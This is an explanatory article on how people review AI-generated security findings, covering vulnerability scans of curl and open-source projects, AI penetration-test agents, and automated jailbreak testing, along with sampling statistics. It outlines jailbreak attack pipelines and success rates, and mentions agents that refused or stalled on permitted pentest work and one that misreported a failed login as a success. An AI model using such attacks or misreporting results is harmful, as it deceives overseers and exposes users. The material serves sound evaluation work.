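# Human review of automated security assessments: sampling, reviewer error and the limits of oversight

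## What an automated assessment reports and what a reviewer checks

In an automated security assessment, a program looks for weaknesses in software, networks or AI models, runs the tests and writes up the results. Today that program is usually an AI system. It produces findings, each a claim that a specific weakness exists or that a specific attack succeeded. In human review, a person examines some or all of these findings and gives each a verdict, such as valid, invalid or harmless. Security teams have always had to check what their scanners report, but an AI system can now produce thousands of findings, each with a fluent explanation, while experts may need hours to settle a handful.

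### Three kinds of assessment

In a source-code search, an AI model reads a program's code and looks for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began with memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Anthropic explained that these errors are fairly easy to confirm because the program crashes or a diagnostic tool catches the bad access. Claude then criticised, de-duplicated and re-ranked the crashes, and people validated what remained. The output is a set of separate reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each finding's record contains the project, the version and location of the code, the class of bug, a severity rating, a description, steps to reproduce the bug and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it.

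The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool with over twenty billion installations, received such a report in May 2026. It came from a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations, and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent several hours reviewing the five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

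In an autonomous penetration test, an AI agent scans a running network, picks targets, tries to break in and reports what worked. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten human professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns tasks to sub-agents and a triage module that checks whether a finding can be reproduced before it is submitted. One configuration submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid. Another, built on a different model, also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid, a difference that the number of submissions alone does not show.

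Automated attacks on AI models try to get past the model's refusal to produce harmful content. An attacking program writes prompts, the target model answers, and an automated judge, often itself a language model, decides whether the answer is harmful. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models this way with 7,826 harmful requests. A quick scorer guided the attacks, and a panel of five other models then re-judged every apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. The main output is a success rate, which for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 was 667 of 7,826 requests, or 8.5%.

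### When the output is "nothing found"

All three kinds of assessment can also report no findings, and such a result is harder to review than a list of findings because there is no specific claim to check. The Mythos report on curl contained the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." This was a good example of such a result because it came with a note on method and a list of the parts of the code that the scan had covered. Five months later, curl shipped a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which covered one class of error in one version of the code, and some of the 22 may have been newer. But anyone who had taken the May result to mean that curl had no vulnerabilities would have been badly misled.

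Other empty results mean only that the assessment never took place. Three of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested reported no vulnerabilities on the university network where the ten professionals found 49 distinct ones between them. Two had refused the task and one had stalled during early reconnaissance. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a less noticeable failure on their own testing platform. A sub-agent sometimes finishes without writing its output file, and the next stage then skips a whole class of vulnerability. This produces "a false negative that looks exactly like a clean result." Their fix is a few lines of ordinary code that detect the missing file and put a diagnostic record in its place.

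Noumi and colleagues found the same problem in attacks on AI models. When the judge cannot score an attempt because the call failed or the provider blocked the response, testing tools often log it as a failed attack. They expect such attempts to include a disproportionate number of real successes, since a provider is more likely to block or cut off a response that was turning harmful. If they are right, this logging makes the target look safer than it is. A reviewer who sees an empty result therefore has to check what ran, which parts of the target it covered, and how many attempts ended without a verdict.

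### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer can first check whether a reported finding reproduces. The outside security firms that Anthropic hires start this way, according to its public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). They reproduce each issue, judge whether the bug is real and how severe it is, and then write the report for the maintainer. Reproduction catches plain misreadings. For example, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", the web's code for a successful request. The server had actually sent the agent back to the login page.

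A problem can be reproducible without being a vulnerability. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail, with files to reproduce them. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as just bugs and found that 3 were not bugs at all. The suggested patch for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

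A reviewer also checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and would gain anything they were not already allowed to have. Anthropic's dashboard mentions real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the affected code is rarely reachable or because the project never promised to defend against that kind of attack. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* describes an example from XBOW, a company that builds attack agents. XBOW plants a secret, unguessable string where no attacker should be able to read it, and ordinary code checks whether the agent has returned it. Returning the string is about as strong as proof of access gets, but some home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the machine, so an agent can retrieve the string without having found a flaw.

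Competent people differ on how severe a finding is. Anthropic records up to three severity ratings for a finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. Of the 45 findings sent to curl, the only one initially rated medium ended up rated low. The project had recently raised its bar for calling anything a low-severity vulnerability, so a few of the findings classed as "just bugs" might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently rate each of 128 findings on a five-level scale, with a third to help resolve disagreements.

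The reviewer also has to identify duplicates. Yu and colleagues merged claims from the same tester that shared a target address, a point of exploitation and a result. They did not count exporting more data through database access already gained as a new finding. Duplicates that are not removed inflate every later total. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, mainly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings.

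### Precision, recall and the reference standard

Measuring how often an assessment is right requires a reference standard. This is the judgement that a study treats as correct when it scores another judgement, such as an expert's reproduction of the flaw. A valid finding, or true positive, is one that the reference standard confirms, so the share of valid findings can change greatly with the standard chosen. Of curl's 45 reports, 11% were valid if the standard is "a vulnerability, in the view of curl's maintainers", and 91% were valid if it is "a real problem in the code". Anthropic's own true-positive rate is based on a standard closer to the second, since it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will not fix.

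*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) provides real counts for the remaining terms. People labelled 1,040 responses from two AI models under attack and judged that 48 of the attacks had succeeded. Those labels are the reference standard. The study then ran eight automated judges on the same responses, including a lexical matcher, which assesses a response by its wording.

| | People: attack succeeded | People: attack failed | Total |
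|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher reports success | 41 | 27 | 68 |
| Matcher reports failure | 7 | 965 | 972 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of items that have the property sought, here 48 of 1,040, or 4.6%. Precision is the share of reported findings that are valid, here 41 of 68, or 60%. Recall is the share of items with the property that the assessment reported, here 41 of 48, or 85%. A judge can have high precision and low recall. Another judge in the same study, the HarmBench classifier, wrongly reported 6 successes and missed 21, for a precision of 82% and a recall of 56%. The rate of agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for either measure, because a program that always answered "failed" would agree with people on 95% of these responses while missing all 48 successes.

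Recall needs the bottom row of the table, and outside a laboratory nobody has it. On the university network, the professionals' 49 vulnerabilities plus one on an old server that only ARTEMIS managed to exploit make at least 50. The better ARTEMIS configuration, with 9 valid findings, therefore had a recall of 18% at most. How far below that it fell is unknown. (The most productive professionals, with 13 valid findings each, could not have exceeded 26%.)

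### Why most reported successes can be false

Noumi and colleagues once had a testing tool report a large number of successful attacks on an AI model. When they read the responses, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase back. They argue that this was arithmetic more than bad luck. Let *p* be the prevalence of real successes, *s* the sensitivity of the scorer (its recall: the chance that it flags a real success) and *f* its false-positive rate (the chance that it flags an attack that failed). Bayes' rule then gives

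precision = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The simple pattern-matching scorers that ship with many tools are assumed to have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, and 5% of attacks are assumed to succeed. Of 1,000 attacks, 50 would then succeed, and the scorer would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 285 of the 950 that failed. A reviewer would therefore receive 330 reported successes, of which 45, or about 14%, were real.

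These values are assumed, and the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The matcher in the table wrongly flagged only 27 of 992 failed attacks (2.7%) and reached 60% precision at nearly the same prevalence. Prevalence matters just as much. If half of all attacks succeeded, 75% of the poor scorer's flags would be correct. But Franco's panel confirmed only 17 successes among 46,956 attempts that used fixed disguises, such as ciphers, against the model Fable 5. On those attempts alone, the poor scorer would have flagged about 14,100, of which some 15 would have been real. As a target gets safer, the reported successes against it therefore become less trustworthy, even though the scorer has not changed.

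Dolan-Gavitt makes the same argument about software, using the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Vulnerabilities are also rare, so XBOW wants each one proved in a way that ordinary code can check, and does not rely on a language model's opinion that the flaw is real.

### Screening and estimation

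People review findings for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Screening checks each finding before someone acts on it. Estimation measures how reliable the whole set is.

The human review of Anthropic's first Firefox bug report to Mozilla consisted entirely of screening. One researcher reproduced the bug on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues validated it again before filing the report. Meanwhile, Anthropic says, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla soon encouraged the researchers to send all their findings in bulk without validating each one, which in effect moved the screening to Mozilla.

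*SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate computers, used human review to estimate the accuracy of the automated judge that decided whether each attack had worked. Reviewers who could not see the judge's verdicts checked a random sample of 100 runs, spread across the systems and defences under study. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs. In the other four, the judge had counted a success that the reviewers rejected.

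That is useful evidence about the judge, but it does not show which verdicts outside the sample are wrong. If a judge with the same error rate had issued 2,000 verdicts, about 76 of the 1,900 that nobody reviewed would be wrong. A sample is enough to estimate an overall success rate, and even to correct it for the judge's errors, but it is probably not enough for someone about to send 1,900 bug reports to volunteer maintainers. Reviewing every verdict can serve both purposes. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which tested a tool that looks for weaknesses in add-on instructions for AI agents, used both methods. Three experts reviewed every finding on a set of add-ons that were probably harmless, but only a sample of the findings from add-ons in public circulation.

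### A single run is also a sample

Even a complete review covers only the findings that one run produced. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four AI models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak machine, with the same instructions and controlling software. The machine had three services to break into. One small open model, qwen2.5-coder, broke into none of them in 21 runs, one in 18, two in 36 and all three in 25. Its average recall on those three weaknesses was 55%, but recall in a single run ranged from 0 to 100%.

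The four models' results differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compromised all three services in 85 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 61. Claude failed completely in 31 runs, nearly all of which were cut short by an overload at Anthropic's servers. An earlier draft of the study wrongly described these interruptions as refusals on safety grounds.

These were small or older models on an easy target. Stronger agents may well vary less, but there is some sign that the variation does not disappear. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS one attempt at a known web flaw at each of several levels of hint. It found the flaw with the most detailed hint, missed it with the next, and found it again with a vaguer one. XBOW dealt with variation by repeating its attacks. In the scan that Dolan-Gavitt describes, its agents attacked each application 100 times for each class of flaw.

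## What a set of reviewed findings can show

People often review some findings to learn about the others. Whether this works depends on how three sets relate. The target population is everything the conclusion is about. The sampling frame is the complete list from which someone picks findings to review. The reviewed set is the part of that list that people have judged.

The largest public case is Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations early access to the Mythos Preview model. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 "candidates", meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude had produced, before anyone sorted them. These candidates are the sampling frame, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%.

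The target population depends on the claim. A claim about how many of Claude's findings are real covers the same 37,966 candidates. A claim about how well Claude finds flaws in software generally covers a much wider population, most of which is not on the list. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that language models do best on software like the code they were trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They expect Mythos to do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. If they are right, even a perfect review of all 37,966 candidates would reveal little about how well Claude finds flaws in a device such as a hospital infusion pump.

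The sampling frame is easy to get wrong. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects to collect its first 23,019 candidates, and its dashboard showed in May that 281 projects had received reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives 281 as the number of projects searched, which implies an average of about 82 candidates per project when the true average was at most 23.

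### The April argument

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it could describe very few of the flaws the model had found, because over 99% of them were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, nevertheless wrote that they had thousands more of high or critical severity. Their support for this was a small reviewed set, and the argument runs as follows:

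1. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of Claude's vulnerability reports. They gave exactly the same severity as Claude in 89% of them, and a severity within one level of Claude's in 98%.
2. The remaining findings are like those 198, so Claude's ratings would hold up equally well among them.
3. A contractor's rating is the right standard for severity.
4. So the remaining findings include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

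Carlini and colleagues state the second premise as a condition ("If these results hold consistently") and say that they cannot be certain of the severities. They do not state the third premise.

The 198 reports would have given a precise enough estimate for a claim about "thousands" if they had been a random sample. The 95% confidence interval for exact agreement would then run from about 84 to 93% (the next section explains how to compute one).

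The two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic rates severity as low, medium, high or critical. If Claude rates a flaw high, a contractor can differ by more than one level only by calling it low. Agreement within one level is therefore easy to reach when most ratings are near the top of the scale, as they probably were here.

The 89% is also an average over all the ratings, while the conclusion includes a separate claim about critical ones. The contractors disagreed with Claude on about 22 of the 198 reports. Suppose Claude had rated 40 of the reports critical and all 22 disagreements were among those. Exact agreement would still be 89% overall, but the contractors would have upheld fewer than half of the critical ratings. Nothing suggests that the disagreements were this concentrated. But estimating the number of critical flaws requires the share of critical ratings that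 reviewers upheld, which Carlini and colleagues don't give.

### Were the 198 typical?

The reports went through several filters before a contractor saw them. Claude ranked the files in each project by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug, and the search began with the most promising ones. A second Mythos agent then read each report and judged whether it was "real and interesting". Anthropic sent the bugs with the highest severity to the contractors. This was a sensible use of scarce experts, but the reports they reviewed were not representative of what the model produced.

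Schneier and Lie call the agreement figure "impressive, but incomplete" because it doesn't measure how often Mythos wrongly flags sound code when nothing filters its output. They cite research on similar models, in which one that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent vulnerabilities in code that had already been fixed.

Selection by severity weakens the April argument less than it would weaken a claim about all of Claude's findings, because the April conclusion covered only the remaining findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and many of the 198 probably had the same ratings. The argument depends more on whether the contractors started with the clearest cases *within* those two levels. If they did, the remaining findings would be less likely to hold up.

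A similar doubt applies to types of bug. Most of the examples that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm and the team had long experience with them. They don't break down the 198 by type. The flaws that Anthropic has since published also include database injection, login bypasses and forged certificates. The severity of such flaws often depends on who is allowed to do what in a working installation, which a model can't always determine from the source code.

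Help Net Security describes a flaw that Claude found in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs. Claude rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored its severity at 2.3, which is low. The attacker would first need to control a part of the system that already held a privileged internal credential.

### What later reviews found

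Six weeks after the April argument, Anthropic published a much better test of it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had by then produced 23,019 candidates in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found 1,587 (90.6%) valid but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

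That is well below what the April figures implied. If the 89% exact agreement had carried over to these findings, reviewers would have confirmed at least 89% of them as high or critical, because exact agreement with either rating counts as confirmation. False alarms explain only part of the gap, since reviewers confirmed just 69% of the 1,587 valid findings as high or critical. The second premise therefore did not hold for the findings where it was needed.

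The conclusion came off better than the premise. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. That is still "thousands", although at 89% it would have been about 5,500. (Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,094 were critical, so the claim of over a thousand critical flaws remained untested.)

The new estimate again assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Without that assumption, the reviews show only that between 1,094 and 5,544 of the 6,202 findings were high or critical. The total would reach 5,544 if reviewers confirmed all 4,450 remaining findings. That is 89% of 6,202, so the rate from April had become the highest still possible.

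Reviewers mostly examined candidates that Claude had rated above medium severity. By that date, the outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities. Subtracting the 1,752 reviewed candidates in the higher-severity group leaves about 150 reviews for the 16,817 candidates rated medium or low. This estimate is slightly off because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 itself. Reviewers had covered 28% of the higher-severity group and less than 1% of the rest.

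Echo, a software supply-chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reports, made a related objection to the 90.8% validity rate for those 1,900 findings. The findings were probably not chosen at random, so the rate may describe only the best candidates. That is a fair warning, but there is no sign in the figures that lower-rated findings were less often valid. By the same subtraction, about 94% of the roughly 150 lower-rated findings were valid, though those may have been hand-picked too.

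### Whose severity rating counts

The contractors in April and the firms in May were working for Anthropic, which doesn't make them wrong. But maintainers know more about how people install and use their software, and they tend to give lower ratings.

Competent judges can disagree widely about how severe a flaw is. Claude rated one flaw in MinIO, a storage system, as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the project settled on medium. The attacker needed an existing master credential and could only read data. Claude's rating was one level too high when measured against the firm's and two levels too high when measured against the project's.

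The broadest comparison with maintainers' severity ratings comes from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Those two overall shares only give a range for the rate at which maintainers upheld Claude's high or critical ratings, from 47% to 56%. The rate is 56% if Claude had also given a high or critical rating to every finding that the maintainers rated that way, because they would then have upheld 51.3 out of every 91.5 such ratings. It is 47% if the maintainers gave a high or critical rating to all of the 8.5% that Claude had rated lower, which would leave 42.8 out of 91.5. Both figures are below the 69% that reviewers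 had confirmed among valid findings in May.

This comparison has its own selection problem because it includes only findings that the maintainer chose to rate, usually in a published security advisory. Reports that a maintainer rejected, or quietly fixed as minor bugs, mostly have no rating, and including them would probably widen the gap. But serious flaws that take a long time to fix are also missing. Garrity doesn't say how many findings had both ratings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since its posts on the subject advertise its own products.

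Echo's smaller comparison points the same way. It covered 27 published vulnerabilities, and the final ratings came from maintainers and independent scorers.

| Severity | Claude's rating | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Claude's rating differed from the final one in 14 of the 27 cases and was too high in 13 of those. Only one of the eight cases it rated critical kept that rating. This is a reason to distrust critical ratings in particular, but eight published cases are far too few to generalize to thousands, and doing so would repeat the mistake in the April argument.

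Claude's ratings may not be stable either. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings on different runs. Tenable sells conventional scanners and recommends keeping them for audits, so it is not neutral. If the result holds more widely, though, the "highest-severity" findings sent to reviewers depend partly on which run produced the ratings.

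### How far the November figures reach

By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, confirming 6,009 and rejecting 367, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The reviewed findings were not a random sample of the candidates. If they had been, the 95% interval for all the candidates would be about 93.6 to 94.8%, but that interval does not apply to the other 31,590 candidates.

It is still possible to calculate limits without assuming anything about those. The lowest possible valid share comes from supposing that none of the unreviewed candidates is valid, and the highest from supposing that all of them are:

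lowest = 6,009 / 37,966 = 15.8%

highest = (6,009 + 31,590) / 37,966 = 99.0%

The valid share of all candidates therefore lies between 16% and 99%. The gap between the two limits always equals the share of candidates nobody has reviewed, here 83 percentage points. To narrow the gap to ten points this way, the firms would have to review 90% of the list.

The range has not steadily narrowed as the firms did more reviews. The August counts below come from Garrity and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

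| 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed | Valid | True-positive rate | Possible valid share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 90.8% | 7–99% |
| 26 August | 26,153 | 5,008 | 4,576 | 91.4% | 17–98% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 94.2% | 16–99% |

The true-positive rate rose between August and November, but the range widened slightly because Claude produced new candidates faster than the firms could review them. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still short of people to validate its findings.

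Nobody seriously believes either extreme. The true figure depends on the valid share among the unreviewed candidates, which can be called *u*:

valid share of all candidates = 0.168 × 94.2% + 0.832 × *u*

The total is 94.2% if *u* is also 94.2%, 74% if *u* is 70%, and 57% if *u* is 50%. The low end looks unlikely, because around nine in ten findings were valid at every count so far. Curl was also sent 45 unreviewed reports, 44 of which Anthropic had rated low, according to Stenberg. Most of these described real problems too, though few were vulnerabilities. But the published counts are not enough to tell a total of 75% from one of 94%.

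Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of 7,349 findings that the company has reported or plans to report, doesn't settle the question. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the 5,276 findings left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries as "validated", but many of them were not. By Anthropic's count, 3,225 findings had gone straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and the company warns that these may include false positives.

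Unless the reviewing firms were often mistaken, Claude found about 6,000 real flaws in open-source software, including duplicates. This lower limit requires no assumptions about the candidates that nobody has reviewed.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic's count of true positives includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will not fix, because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see the report. Anthropic says a firm may err in either direction and calls the count only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws by 2 November.

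The true-positive rate is a poor guide to how many *new* vulnerabilities Claude has found, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues. The paper also finds it odd that the rate rose to 94.2% while the ledger filled with duplicates and withdrawn findings. KIberblick, which checked VulnCheck's numbers against the dashboard, notes that the rate counts duplicates as valid, so more duplicates need not lower it.

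In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also misreads the jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the same bugs first. EconoTimes adds that the two earlier entries were labelled "merged", so the two counts are not comparable.

Other people also find the same bugs. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more independent rediscovery as models improve. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A finding can therefore be new when Claude makes it but already known to the maintainer when Anthropic reports it, and it is still a true positive.

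The ledger's 1,654 duplicates show roughly how much the definition could matter. If all of them were among the 6,009 valid findings, only 4,355 of the 6,376 reviewed findings, or 68%, would be both real and distinct. The actual figure is probably higher, because at least some of the duplicates went straight to maintainers without review. Excluding bugs that others had already reported, and those that maintainers will not fix, would lower it by an unknown amount.

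Even with the definition unchanged, better new findings cannot fully explain the rise from 91.4% to 94.2%. Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings grew by 1,368, but the number of valid ones grew by 1,433, so at least 65 findings that had counted as invalid in August must since have become valid or dropped out of the count. If the August verdicts had stayed as they were and every new finding had been valid, the rate would have reached only 93.2%.

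## Drawing a random sample of findings

Pollsters can describe a whole country from a thousand interviews when they choose people at random. The outside firms' 6,376 reviews of Claude's candidates did not cover a random sample, and more reviews of findings picked in the same way would not make up for that.

### Why chance matters more than size

A large sample can be less accurate than a much smaller random one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of Covid vaccination with the official count of vaccinated adults. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, but by mid-May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. Another, a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook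 survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people.

The error of any sample, however someone chose it, is the product of three quantities:

error = *r* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the size of the sample and *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured property. The first term, *r*, is the correlation between being in the sample and having the property. If a lottery picks the sample, *r* is zero on average and typically about 1/√*N* in size, so the likely error can be calculated in advance. With any other method, *r* can be much larger, and its size can't be determined from the sample alone.

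In a large population, even a tiny correlation between whether people respond and how they would answer can make a sample much less informative. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollster had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but Trump voters were still slightly less likely to take part, with an average correlation of about −0.004. As a result, the 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted Trump's share of the vote only about as accurately as a random sample of 19 would have.

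The same formula applies to Anthropic's 37,966 candidates. Suppose that 85% of them were valid. A correlation of only 0.12 between being valid and being reviewed would then produce the 94.2% that the firms found, and the estimate from their 6,376 reviews would be about as accurate as one from 15 candidates drawn at random. The 85% is hypothetical, but a mild preference for reviewing clear-cut cases could create a correlation of 0.12.

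### Freezing the list and drawing the seed

Someone other than the tool's operator should draw the sample, because the operator often knows roughly which findings are weak and has an interest in the result. The first step is to freeze the sampling frame by merging known duplicates, numbering every finding and saving a dated copy. Anthropic's list grew by nearly 12,000 candidates between August and November, so a "random sample of Claude's findings" would be ambiguous without a date. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents, lets others check later that the list stayed the same.

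Reviewers should draw the seed, the starting number from which a program generates the sequence of picks, only after the findings can no longer be changed. The same seed, list and program always give the same sample. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, explains why this order matters in election audits. If a cheat can still change results after learning which ones auditors will check, they can leave those alone and falsify the rest. With security findings, an operator who saw the sample early could tidy up the 400 selected reports and leave thousands of others as they were.

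An operator who chooses the seed can bias the sample even if the seed is recorded. If the operator already knew which findings were false, they could try twenty seeds and submit the one whose sample contained the fewest false findings. With 400 reviews and a true validity of 85%, this would raise the reported rate by about 3 percentage points on average. Rerunning the program wouldn't reveal the bias, because it would produce the same sample.

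Calandrino and colleagues therefore have several people roll dice in private and bring the numbers in sealed envelopes. A computer combines the numbers into one seed, which is unpredictable as long as at least one participant is honest. For a security assessment, the tool's vendor, the client and the reviewing firm could each contribute some digits. Election officials in Orange County, California, do something similar in public. *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives a 20-digit number that members of the public and others produced with ten-sided dice. Observers can use the number to reproduce the sample of ballots.

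US rules for auditing medical bills are a useful model for documenting a random sample. *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires auditors to keep the sampling frame, the random seed, the name of the software and a record of every step, so that someone else can repeat the draw. Under the same guidance, if the records for a sampled claim never arrive, the auditor counts the claim as improperly paid.

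Reviewers need a rule for findings they can't confirm or rule out. They should not replace a finding that is hard to reproduce with an easier one, because the hard ones are probably valid less often. They can calculate the share of valid findings twice, counting the unresolved ones first as invalid and then as valid, and report both figures. If 12 of 400 findings are unresolved, the two figures differ by 3 percentage points.

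### The estimate and its interval

In a simple random sample, every possible set of *n* findings from a frame of *N* has the same chance of selection. If reviewers confirm *x* of them, the estimated valid share is *p* = *x*/*n*. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true share, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √(1 − *n*/*N*)

The second factor, the finite-population correction, falls to zero when reviewers have judged the whole list, because nothing is left to estimate. When they have judged less than 5% of the list, it reduces the standard error by less than 3%, so they can ignore it.

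For *An Empirical Study on Virtual Reality Software Security Weaknesses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a largely automated process to collect 1,681 weaknesses from the change histories of 334 virtual-reality projects, then drew 318 at random. Two researchers independently checked whether each weakness was real and correctly classified, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The reviewers confirmed 309, or 97.2%. The standard error of that rate is 0.93 percentage points, or 0.84 with the finite-population correction.

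The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. If Xu and colleagues had confirmed all 318 weaknesses they checked, the standard error would have been zero and the interval would have shrunk to exactly 100%, leaving no uncertainty about the 1,363 weaknesses that nobody checked.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true share, not from the estimate. It contains every true share that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed result. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

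(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The range of 84 to 93% given earlier for the 198 contractor reviews is a Wilson interval.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval comes directly from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true share at which the chance of 309 or more confirmations out of 318 would be 2.5%, and its upper limit is the share at which the chance of 309 or fewer would be 2.5%. If the draws are independent, the interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, and it is usually a little wider than 95% coverage requires.

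| Method | 95% interval for 309 of 318 |
|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 95.3–99.0% |
| Wilson | 94.7–98.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 94.7–98.7% |
| Wilson, with finite-population correction | 95.0–98.4% |

The first three rows ignore the size of the list. The last row accounts for it by replacing *n* in the Wilson formula with *n*/(1 − *n*/*N*), here 392. The resulting interval implies that about 27 to 84 of the 1,681 recorded weaknesses are wrong in some way. Xu and colleagues report an interval of 95.3 to 98.7%. Those limits equal 303/318 and 314/318, which suggests that the team resampled its verdicts by computer, another common method. The choice of method hardly matters here, but it does in small samples. If reviewers confirm 20 findings out of 20, the first method in the table gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval starts at 84% and the exact one at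 83%.

### Where 385 comes from

People who plan a review often hear that they need 385 items. That number comes from setting the margin of error, 1.96 standard errors, to 5 points and solving for *n*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²

Nobody knows *p* before the review, so the planner assumes the worst case, 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25. This gives a sample size of 384.2, rounded up to 385.

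For a short list, the finite-population correction divides the 384.2 by 1 + 383.2/*N*, where *N* is the number of findings. A list of 500 findings then needs 218 reviews, one of 10,000 needs 370 and one of a million needs 385. Above a few thousand findings, the size of the list hardly affects the number of reviews needed. Xu and colleagues write that they used a formula for "unknown populations", which would have given 385. The corrected formula gives 313 for their 1,681 weaknesses, so they probably used a version of it to get their 318.

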